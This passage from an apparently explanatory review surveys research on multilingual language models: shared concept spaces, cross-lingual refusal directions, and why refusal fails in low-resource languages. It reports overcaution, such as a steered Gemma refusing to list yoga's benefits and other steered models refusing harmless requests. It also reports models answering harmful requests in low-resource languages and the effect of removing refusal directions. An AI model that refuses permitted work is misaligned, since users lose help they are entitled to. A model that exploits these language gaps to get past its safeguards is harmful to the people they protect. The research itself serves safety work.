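Qian and Scherrer compared four kinds of vector and found that, in Gemma 3, the switch to English comes one layer before the content. The table shows how much each vector improved the match with a good English translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| What they copied or added | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from the same passage | 8.0 | 28.5 |
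| Vector from a different passage | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average over all passages | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Average difference between good and bad runs | 6.7 | 29.4 |

All four jump together at layer 16, so the signal arriving there is an instruction to write English that is the same for every passage. If the model were translating the passage into English at this point, the vector from the right passage should score higher than one from a wrong passage. That difference first appears at layer 17, where the right passage scores 36.1 and a wrong one 31.8. When both runs had the same target language, so that only the content could change, the right passage improved the translation slightly at layer 17 and a wrong one made it worse. The reading test also indicates that content arrives at layer 17.

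Qian and Scherrer call this an English default, but it may be a little broader. In the one case where the copied vector came from a translation into German, it also took effect early, well before switches such as the one from Nynorsk to Swedish. At one point they describe it as a default to English and other high-resource languages in Latin script, which would fit with Llama 2 settling on Italian by layer 12.

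The order of language and content may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

An important limitation of the experiments is that Qian and Scherrer changed only the vector of the prompt's last token, at one layer at a time. This shows when information becomes usable at that position, but the model may have worked it out earlier, at the tokens of the passage. When a copied vector has no effect, the information may be somewhere else.

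A probe can find a signal that has little effect at the layer where it is found, and can miss one that has a large effect. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features were enough to describe over 90% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish, yet copying the entire vector at layer 24 switched only about 6–7% of the answers. In the switch to English, copying whole vectors put 76–97% of answers into English, but changing the features that seemed to represent the languages did nothing.

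### What languages don't share

The middle layers can represent concepts in a shared space and still encode which language a sentence is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran 400,000 sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French versions through the smallest Llama 3.2 model. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of the sentence vectors were closer to the average for their own language than to the average for either of the others. A classifier for about 200 languages scored 0.91 out of 1 on the vectors from the first layer and at least 0.88 on those from every other layer.

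Martins and Dunn conclude that no layer is free of language, but add that this doesn't rule out shared concepts. If a vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part, Spanish sentences will be closest to the Spanish average even when they share every concept with their Portuguese versions. The result is evidence against a pivot that replaces the original language with English, at least in this small model.

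They also found a bias unrelated to English. *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("this document will be published this week") is correct in both Spanish and Portuguese. The model's representations of 70 such sentences were closer to Portuguese in the first layers, but shifted towards Spanish from the fourth layer on.

A stronger objection to full sharing concerns the model's components rather than its vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that move information from one token's vector to another's. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that matter in two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country. The model has to get from Laver to Australia and then to Canberra.

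The researchers asked such questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and found one pool of heads that served all five languages and separate pools for the four non-English languages. They then disabled each pool by replacing its output with an average. The drops in the table are calculated from the average change in log-probability.

| | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Qwen 2.5 (72B) |
|---|---|---|
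| Heads in the shared pool | 70 | 42 |
| Heads in each language's own pool | 8–31 | 28–87 |
| Fall in probability of the right answer without the shared pool | 81–87% | 57–68% |
| Fall without the language's own pool | 8–28% | 39–61% |

Disabling randomly chosen heads instead never caused a drop of more than about 5%. Llama therefore relies mostly on shared heads, while Qwen relies on both shared and language-specific heads. The language-specific heads hardly overlap between languages, though this is partly because Kim and colleagues excluded the heads common to all five languages before identifying the language-specific ones.

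Kim and colleagues also took questions that a model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, and doubled the output of the shared heads. This corrected 37–52% of the wrong answers in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen. Doubling the output of random heads corrected an average of 10% and 5%, respectively. In many of these cases, the model had the knowledge, but its signal was too weak to produce the correct answer. Refusals learned in English might fail in Korean for a similar reason, though the study tested only factual questions.

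### Which reading fits which models?

Word order is perhaps the clearest test of the pivot reading. English and German put the adjective first ("the red apple", *der rote Apfel*), while French usually puts it after the noun (*la pomme rouge*). A model that drafted an English sentence and then translated it should start from "red" whatever the target language. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that Llama 3 instead starts from the English word that fits the target language's word order. The logit lens shows "apple" in the middle layers when the model translates from German into French, and "red" when it translates from French into German.

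Activation patching gave similar results. In eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type, word order took effect at an earlier layer than the output language, and the concept took effect last. The separate effect of word order was small, raising the probability of the words it favoured by at most 10 percentage points.

The decoded words don't always match the input language either. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) tested a model on questions about 948 audio clips, all in English. Of the real words that ranked first in its middle layers, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese. So much Chinese would be unexpected if the model simply worked in English, but it could appear if the model worked with concepts and each was decoded as the nearest word in any language.

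A literal English pivot is therefore the weakest of the three readings. For Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, which were trained mostly on English, the evidence best fits a shared concept space that leans towards English, though the logit lens exaggerates this lean. The lean is still real, because English vectors worked best when Schut and colleagues steered several such models towards particular words, and the English default in Gemma 3 changes what the model writes.

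The lean towards English is weaker or absent in models trained on a more balanced mix of languages. Apertus shows little of it, and mGPT, a small model, shows no English in its middle layers. Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, leans towards Chinese instead.

Very little evidence exists for the most capable commercial models beyond Anthropic's work on the much older Claude 3.5 Haiku. That work is also consistent with a shared concept space biased towards English.

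## Does refusal rest on the same internal direction in every language?

A model that refuses harmful requests in both English and Thai might use one mechanism or two. The evidence for a shared concept space doesn't show which, because it comes mostly from tests with single words, facts and sums. To study refusal itself, researchers compute the refusal direction separately in each language, check whether the directions are similar, and test whether a direction from one language changes refusals in another.

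### Building and comparing directions

The usual recipe comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For a given layer and token position, the direction in language ℓ is a difference of means:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|H_\ell|}\sum_{x \in H_\ell} v(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N_\ell|}\sum_{x \in N_\ell} v(x)$$

where $H_\ell$ is a set of harmful requests, $N_\ell$ a set of harmless ones, and *v*(*x*) the model's vector for request *x*. Arditi and colleagues used 128 English requests of each kind and read the vectors just after the end of the user's message, where the model is about to answer. Each layer and position gives a different arrow, so they kept the one that changed refusals most while disturbing other behaviour least.

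Researchers tested this direction on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added it to the models' activations, the models refused even harmless requests. Gemma, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. To test whether the direction causes refusal, the researchers also removed it, and the models refused less often.

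Subtracting one average from the other also makes languages easier to compare. If a vector is roughly the sum of a meaning part and a language part, the language part is the same in both averages and cancels out, leaving whatever separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Some of that difference may be subject matter, since the harmful requests came from lists of crimes and abuse and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions.

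To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(r_a, r_b) = \frac{r_a \cdot r_b}{\lVert r_a \rVert \, \lVert r_b \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the English arrow is (3, 4), as in the earlier two-number example, a Thai arrow of (4, 3) has a cosine of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 with it, and one of (8, −6) has a cosine of 0. An arrow of (6, 8) is twice as long as the English one but has a cosine of 1 with it, so two languages can share a direction even if harmful and harmless requests are much further apart in one of them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random arrows almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even a modest cosine is unlikely to be chance.

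### Fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate these English requests into 13 other languages for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They first measured how often Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 complied with the harmful ones. No model complied with more than 30% in any language except Yoruba, where the rates were 82.9% for Llama, 74.0% for Qwen and 56.6% for Gemma. The paper calls a language "safety-aligned" for a model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it.

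The cosine similarities between different languages' refusal directions were consistently high, peaking near layer 12 in Llama, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma. These are roughly the middle layers, where other researchers have found the most overlap between languages in general.

The directions also had similar effects in every safety-aligned language. When Wang and colleagues added the English, German or Thai direction, compliance with harmful requests fell to nearly zero in most languages. If the models refused in German and Thai through unrelated mechanisms, the Thai direction should have had little effect in German.

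Yoruba was the exception. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma cut compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, compared with zero in most other languages. A direction computed from Yoruba requests had little effect on other languages in Llama and Qwen. It had more effect in Gemma, the model that refused most often in Yoruba.

The claim of universality therefore covers only languages in which the model already refuses. The method also favours these languages, because Wang and colleagues dropped the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse before computing each direction. This probably removed many of the Yoruba requests. When Llama did refuse Yoruba requests, its replies typically began with the English word "I".

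### Why do refusals still fail?

Even if refusal rests on the same direction in every language, models refuse harmful requests more often in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to how far apart the vectors of harmful and harmless requests lie. In English, these vectors form two clearly separate clusters, but in other languages the clusters lie closer together, and the harmful requests that a model answers fall between them. In six languages, the researchers shifted the vectors of harmful requests that the models had answered towards those of refused requests, and the models then answered at most a quarter of them.

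They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each request, let *a* be its average distance to requests of its own kind and *b* its average distance to requests of the other kind. Then

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score for a language is the average over all requests. It is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. Each cell below gives the silhouette score, followed by the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

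| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.50 / 1.9 | 0.22 / 3.5 | 0.23 / 11.9 | 0.24 / 10.0 | 0.32 / 82.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.39 / 9.6 | 0.24 / 13.5 | 0.20 / 14.9 | 0.21 / 21.0 | 0.29 / 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.31 / 0.4 | 0.29 / 1.4 | 0.28 / 3.1 | 0.28 / 4.5 | 0.23 / 56.6 |

English has the highest silhouette score in all three models, as the explanation predicts, and Gemma's scores fall as its compliance rises. But Yoruba scores higher than German in Llama and Qwen, even though Llama complied with harmful requests over 20 times as often in Yoruba as in German. Weak separation, at least as this score measures it, therefore can't fully explain compliance.

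Wang and colleagues attribute this to the compactness of the Yoruba clusters. The score is a ratio, so two tight clusters close together (*a* = 1, *b* = 1.5) get 0.33, while two loose ones much further apart (*a* = 6, *b* = 8) get only 0.25. Their reply is fair, but it also makes the silhouette score a poor test of their explanation. Aziz and colleagues dispute the explanation, arguing that models often still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in languages where they fail to refuse.

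### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, so its behaviour could be specific to it. To find out, Ivanova repeated the experiments on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with three more languages: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Tajik, a close relative of Farsi written in Cyrillic; and Bashkir, a Turkic language with about 1.1 million native speakers in Russia.

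| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | After adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

In percentage points, adding the English direction had the largest effect in Tajik (49 points) and the smallest in Belarusian (23). But Belarusian had only about 24 points to lose. The proportional reductions are a better guide:

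- Belarusian: (0.24 − 0.01) / 0.24 = 96%
- Bashkir: (0.88 − 0.41) / 0.88 = 53%
- Tajik: (0.92 − 0.43) / 0.92 = 53%

The English direction therefore eliminated nearly all compliance in Belarusian and about half in the other two. In Gemma, it had cut compliance in Yoruba by 52%, so Yoruba no longer looks unusual. Ivanova correctly describes these effects as only partial, but it is striking that a direction computed entirely from English halves compliance in a language where the model otherwise answers nine in ten harmful requests. Adding more of the direction might reduce compliance further, since Aziz and colleagues found that lower-resource languages need more of it to reach peak refusal.

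The silhouette scores support the distance explanation better here than in the original study. Languages with lower scores also have fewer refusals, and only Bashkir and Tajik are out of order. Their scores are close, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.045–0.061 for Bashkir and 0.061–0.082 for Tajik.

Ivanova compared refusal directions at layer 30 and found that only the Belarusian one was roughly parallel to the English one. The Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one, so the two were nearly at right angles. However, Bashkir aligned better with English at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik did at around layers 20 to 25. Comparing directions at a single layer can therefore miss alignment at other layers.

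### The ceiling effect

In her other test, Ivanova checked whether compliance rises without the direction. This is hard to read in Bashkir and Tajik, because compliance can't go above 100%. Qwen already complied with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, leaving room for a rise of only 8 points. She therefore calculated the share of the available room that each direction accounts for:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

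where *c* is the compliance rate. For the English direction in Tajik, compliance went from 0.920 to 0.991. That is a rise of just 7 points, but Δ is 0.071 / 0.080, or 89%. The raw numbers can mislead in the other direction too. With the Tajik direction, compliance in Tajik was 92%, which looks like a strong effect until one notices that it was 92% to begin with, so Δ is zero.

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to change refusals reliably in any language. This is about right for Bashkir, although its direction accounted for 25% of the possible increase in compliance in Belarusian. It is too strong for Tajik. By her own formula, the Tajik direction accounted for 30% of the possible increase in English and 63% in Belarusian, where compliance rose from 25% to 72%. So even in Tajik, where Qwen hardly ever refuses, harmful and harmless requests differ partly along a direction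 that affects refusal in other languages. This fits her broader description of universality as a matter of degree.

These results come from one model and from machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, not as a native speaker, and she is least confident about Bashkir. Garbled translations would make harmful requests harder for the model to recognise, which would lower the silhouette score and distort the direction. This could explain why Bashkir has both the lowest score and the direction least like the English one. The Yoruba translations in the original study have a similar weakness. When translated back into English, they scored 72 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 82 to 91 for the other languages checked.

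### Does the same effect mean the same direction?

A refusal direction from one language can work in another even if the two languages' directions are not identical. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of professional advice and of questions too vague to answer. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the increase was nearly the same for every direction. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for more context.

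Joad and colleagues compared kinds of refusal, not languages, but the same may be true of languages. The Thai direction's effect in German shows that the later layers respond similarly to both languages' directions. The evidence that the directions themselves are nearly the same comes from their cosine similarities, which are high only where the model refuses reliably. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine similarities between the English direction and those of four African languages were mostly near zero or negative.

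A higher refusal rate also doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, as the yoga example shows. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) added the English refusal direction to four models and tested them in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. In the largest, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose by 96 to 100 percentage points, but there are no figures for harmless requests. The same method made the small Llama 3 refuse almost every harmless request. In Qwen 2.5, the strongest setting raised the refusal rate for harmful Hausa requests by 51 percentage points, but the model also refused half of the harmless ones. Many of the smaller models' responses counted as refusals were only statements that the model was unsure of the language.

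Faruna also reports that the English direction fails in Arabic, where adding it to Qwen 2.5 made refusals rarer. This conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues, who single out only Yoruba. But the two studies also disagree about the unaltered model. Faruna reports that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen refused 11% of harmful Arabic requests, while Wang and colleagues report about 84%. Different requests are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, so the cause is probably how the model generated its answers or how the researchers counted refusals. The Arabic failure needs independent replication before it can be treated as strong evidence.

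### Smaller parts than a direction

A direction is an average, so it can hide differences among its components. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons that support refusal in Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1. Fewer than 0.3% of neurons supported refusal in both English and another language, and the models were safer in languages that shared more of these neurons with English. Disabling the shared neurons in Qwen raised the attack success rate on non-English MultiJail requests from 22% to 34%, while disabling random neurons raised it by about 1 point.

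Much of what supports refusal may lie outside the safety neurons that languages share. When Zhang and colleagues disabled all of a language's safety neurons, shared or not, the success rate of attacks on Qwen rose from 20% to 52% (an average that includes English), so nearly half of attacks still failed. They infer that other languages have no defences of their own and rely strictly on the English ones, but their figures seem to support only a weaker claim.

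How much the languages share may also depend on the model. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) broke the vectors of three models into features and identified those that best predicted a harmful or a safe answer in each of eight languages. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, these safety features pointed in similar directions to the features that identify the language, especially in the late layers, so changing them could also change the language of the answer. In Gemma 2, the two kinds of feature were largely separate. English had the least in common with the other languages, which would be surprising if refusal in those languages relied on English.

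These results are based on only five features of each kind per language and layer. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own feature-finding tools for Llama and Qwen but used Google's for Gemma, so part of the difference between models may come from the tools.

### How far does "universal" hold?

The effect of the English direction can fairly be called universal. Apart from the doubtful Arabic result, adding it made models refuse more in every language discussed here, including those where they seldom refuse without it. The term fits the directions themselves less well. They are nearly parallel in languages where a model already refuses most harmful requests, including Belarusian, where it still answers a quarter of them. In Bashkir and several African languages the match is poor, at least at the layers researchers have compared, though bad translation may be part of the reason.

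On the question of whether models have a value core, this is the best evidence so far that one internal representation drives behavior in many languages, but it covers only refusal. All of it comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024.

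## When refusal fails, has the model missed the harm or failed to act on it?

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may have missed the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. The answer can look the same either way, but the remedy differs. A model that missed the harm needs to learn more about harm in Amharic, while one that recognised it might need only a small adjustment. In 2026 two teams examined the internals of some of the same models and reached very different conclusions.

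### A signal that falls short

Aziz and colleagues argue that models often recognise the harm. They computed a single refusal direction from requests in ten high-resource languages, then measured how far requests in other languages extend along it. They did this at the layer where the direction most influenced refusals, which was layer 15 in Qwen 2.5, layer 20 in Gemma 2 and layer 10 in Llama 3.1.

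To measure how well these harmfulness scores separate the two kinds of request, they used the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUC} = P\bigl(s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\bigr)$$

An AUC of 1 means every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Across the 23 languages, the AUC was mostly above 0.85, and even the lowest values in low-resource languages were far above 0.5. Some languages had a high AUC but very few refusals.

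However, harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average. An example with invented numbers shows why this could prevent refusals. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6.

| | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmful requests | 9, 10, 11 (mean 10) | 4, 5, 6 (mean 5) |
| Scores of harmless requests | 1, 2, 3 (mean 2) | 0, 1, 2 (mean 1) |
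| AUC | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful requests refused | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The scores separate the requests perfectly in both languages, but in the low-resource language no harmful request gets past 6. A threshold of 3 would fix this. (If one of the harmless requests there scored 4.5 instead of 2, it would outscore one harmful request, and the AUC would fall to 8/9, or 0.89.)

Real models probably don't have such a sharp threshold. But adding the refusal direction, which raises a request's score, restored many refusals in low-resource languages.

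### Four African languages

Oppong and colleagues found that very little of the English refusal signal carries over to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built a dataset called LoDNA from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of English questions that a chatbot should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions to produce a literal version, then wrote a localised version phrased as people in their community would ask it. In a Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, for example, the literal version uses *bandia* for "fake" and the localised version uses *feki*, a borrowing from English.

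For each language ℓ, they computed the arrow $r_\ell$ from the average safe prompt to the average harmful one. They then calculated how much of the English arrow it contains:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

The retained component is the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores in another language, measured along the English direction, as a percentage of the English gap. In the toy example, the gap is 8 in English and 4 in the other language, so the retained component is 50%. The table gives the real figures for the literal translations.

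| | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −1.1% | −7.4% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | −1.2% | 2.1% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | 1.0% | −0.6% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 8.6% | 3.7% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. A negative figure means that harmful requests scored lower than safe ones on average.

Localising the requests changed little. The cosines between the literal and localised arrows were 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model groups the two versions by meaning, but the cosines would be high in any case, because both arrows start from the same average of safe prompts and some rewrites change only a word or two.

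Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't pass them to whatever produces refusals. This is closer to the view of Aziz and colleagues than one would expect from the figures. They point to a case where Mistral offered, in Swahili, to find a buyer for stolen goods. Oppong and colleagues write that the model clearly understood the request, but their note on the same example describes its understanding as limited.

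They also estimated how likely the models were to begin with a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili *samahani*, and got an average of about 1%. This surely understates how often the models refuse. For example, Llama declined the request about the fake bank account without apologizing, saying in Swahili that it was unable to open accounts.

### Can both results be right?

Both teams tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 in Swahili and Amharic, but they went about it differently.

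| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen | 16 in both |
| Source of the direction | Ten high-resource languages | English |
| Harmful requests | Machine translations | Translations corrected by native speakers |
| Harmless requests | The same requests in every language | Text from unrelated datasets |
| Measure | AUC | Retained component |

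The choice of measure explains part of the conflict. The retained component depends only on the gap between the averages, while the AUC also depends on how widely the scores vary, so a model can lose most of the gap and still separate harmful from harmless requests well. In the toy example, a language that retains 10% of the English gap has a gap of 0.8 points. If the scores for each type of request follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, the AUC is 0.92. With a standard deviation of 2, it is only 0.61.

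This can't explain the negative figures, though. If harmful requests score lower than harmless ones on average, the AUC should normally be below 0.5. The retained component is negative for three of the four combinations of model and language that both teams tested, so the two sets of results do conflict.

The two teams' choice of layers may explain some of this in Llama, where the layers are six apart, but hardly in Qwen, where they are adjacent. The language each direction came from probably isn't the main reason either. Ivanova found that directions from languages such as Bashkir and Tajik work poorly, but both teams took theirs from languages in which the models refuse reliably. English alone can also be enough. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a classifier on Qwen's vectors for English requests and got an AUC of 0.99 in Swahili and 0.98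 in Amharic.

That leaves the prompts, which are the most likely cause. Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from a different source for English than for the African languages. For Twi, they used sentences from a translation corpus. The arrows could therefore point in different directions because the safe texts differ in subject and style, even if the model represents harm the same way in both languages.

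Aziz and colleagues' prompts have the opposite bias. In every language, the harmful requests are translations of the same requests about crimes, and the harmless ones are translations of the same requests about everyday tasks. A direction that partly tracks subject or wording would separate the two sets even if the model recognised no harm. Applying both measures to the same prompts would show how much of the conflict remains.

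### Harmless requests that look harmful

Balani and Panda tested how much this second bias matters. They ran their classifier on an easy set, whose harmless requests are everyday instructions, and on a hard set, whose harmless requests resemble the harmful ones. For example, asking how to kill a frozen computer program resembles asking how to kill a person. The hard set comes from XSTest, a collection built to test whether models refuse harmless requests by mistake. In both cases they trained the classifier only on English and applied it unchanged to translations.

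| AUC, easy set / hard set | Qwen 2.5 | Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 / 0.56 | 0.91 / 0.55 |

The hard set made almost no difference in English or French but a large one in the three low-resource languages. In Amharic, the classifier did little better than guessing.

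Bad translation may explain part of the drop. XSTest often uses English words that have both a violent and an innocent meaning. If the translator picks the violent one, a harmless request can become harmful, and the test would then count a correct judgement as a mistake.

Balani and Panda checked for bad translations by translating the requests back into English. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68 out of 100 for similarity to the original. Yet in Qwen, the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. This suggests that bad translation doesn't fully explain the drops, but the score counts matching characters, so a single wrong word would hardly affect it.

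How the model splits words into tokens may matter too. Qwen uses about eight tokens of Telugu for each English word, but only about one of Mandarin. These differences seem to account for roughly half the effect of a language's resource level, although nine languages are too few to be sure. Hindi's AUC fell by only 0.07, even though Qwen uses slightly more tokens for Hindi than for Amharic.

These results are good evidence that models lose some of their ability to recognize harm in low-resource languages, but don't rule out that some of it remains. A model that could only tell plainly criminal requests from everyday ones would still be able to refuse most of the requests Aziz and colleagues used, yet the models often answered them.

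### Requests the model doesn't understand

A model can also fail to understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes a test of whether models can identify the goal of a request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters did so for 99.2% of English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Other groups of models did so for 60.1% to 94.7% of requests in those languages.

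The four smaller models gave harmful answers less often in the lower-resource languages (52.7%, compared with 64.3% in English), but they didn't refuse more often. More of their answers failed to carry out the request. When they understood a request, they gave a harmful answer about as often as in English.

Aziz and colleagues' three models are in the same size range. They may therefore have barely understood some of the Amharic requests they failed to refuse, even if a few recognisable words were enough to raise the harmfulness score.

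### From recognising harm to refusing

The best evidence that a model can recognise harm and still not refuse comes from languages it knows fairly well. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major languages of India. They paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one, so that a direction separating the two would be less likely to reflect subject matter. They then translated the pairs into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

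In the middle layers, the arrows from harmless to harmful requests had a cosine of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. The English arrow was 37.4 units long, and the Indian-language arrows were 22 to 25. By the formula of Oppong and colleagues, the retained component would be about 53% to 60%, far more than in any of the African languages they studied. The signal is weaker than in English, as Aziz and colleagues found, but it points in nearly the same direction.

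Adding this direction at layer 10 each time the model produced a token made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

The refusal takes shape in later layers. The change in the vectors associated with refusing was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction and largest in the last layers. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. For each layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely linked to harmful requests. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two in the last layer. The model therefore seems to recognise harm using components that are largely shared across languages,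 but to refuse using components that differ by language.

The model also uses English between reading a question and answering it. It wrote out its reasoning almost entirely in English script, even when the question was in an Indian language. By layer 9, the logit lens already showed English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful".

Kompella and Mahajan found the same loss of shared experts in a version of Qwen 3, which answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. But they tested adding the direction only in Sarvam, and on a small number of requests.

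The answer therefore probably depends on the language. When Sarvam fails to refuse in Hindi or Tamil, it usually seems to have recognised the harm but not acted on it. In Amharic, the small Qwen model has a weak signal to begin with and often may not understand the request.

### Resetting the threshold

If the signal is present but too low, developers could reset the threshold for each language instead of retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues do this in three steps:

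1. Combine the refusal directions of the ten high-resource languages into a set of ten coordinates, which holds more information than a single direction.
2. Train a small classifier on those coordinates, using examples from the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. The examples also set the threshold.
3. When a new request arrives, add the refusal direction if the classifier labels the request harmful, and remove the direction if it labels it harmless.

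They add the same amount for every language. It is the distance from the lower quartile of harmless scores to the upper quartile of harmful scores in the high-resource languages.

The table shows selectivity (refusals of harmful requests minus refusals of harmless ones), averaged over the six low-resource languages. CAST is an earlier method that also steers a model towards refusal when a request looks harmful. Aziz and colleagues gave CAST the same examples.

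| Selectivity (percentage points) | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| CAST | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| New method, no target-language examples | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| New method, 32 examples of each kind | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The new method did far better than CAST, the best existing method tested, but CAST did no better than no intervention. The new method's improvement over no intervention was about 20 points. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Without the target-language examples, Llama did worse than with no intervention.

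The method also worked on IndoSafety, the set of requests written or edited by native speakers of Indonesian languages. Qwen's refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 68.1%, Gemma's from 14.9% to 88.7% and Llama's from 16.2% to 60.4%.

Aziz and colleagues report that steering hardly changed the models' scores on a general-knowledge exam. But most of those scores were already close to the 25% that guessing would give, so the exam couldn't have revealed much damage. The only harmless requests they tested were everyday instructions. Given the results on XSTest, steering might make the models refuse many more harmless requests that look harmful.

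The remaining failures suggest a different problem in each model. Of the harmful requests Gemma still answered, the classifier had labelled 94% harmless. Of those Qwen still answered, it had labelled 68% harmful, and Qwen answered them even after the researchers added the direction. The clearest case is Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful requests but the model still answered well over half of those. Recognising harm was not enough to make Qwen refuse in that case, at least when the only remedy was to add a fixed amount of one direction.

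### Shared safety neurons

Other researchers have tried to find and strengthen the individual parts of a model that produce refusals. Zhang and colleagues did this with neurons, which they define as single rows or columns of the matrices in a model's attention heads. For each language, they disabled each neuron in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. In each layer, they took the 3% of neurons with the largest effect on responses to harmful requests and discarded any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary requests. This removed more than 90% of them, and the rest are that language's safety neurons. Those that also appear on the English list are the shared safety neurons.

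Disabling the shared neurons in Llama 3.1 raised the attack success rate on MultiJail requests outside English from 35% to 41%, while disabling random neurons raised it to 36%. The shared neurons matter, but the effect is smaller than in Qwen 3, where the rate rose by 12 points.

Zhang and colleagues then trained only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of each model's parameters, on harmful English requests, their translations and suitable refusals. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail, averaged over English and six other languages.

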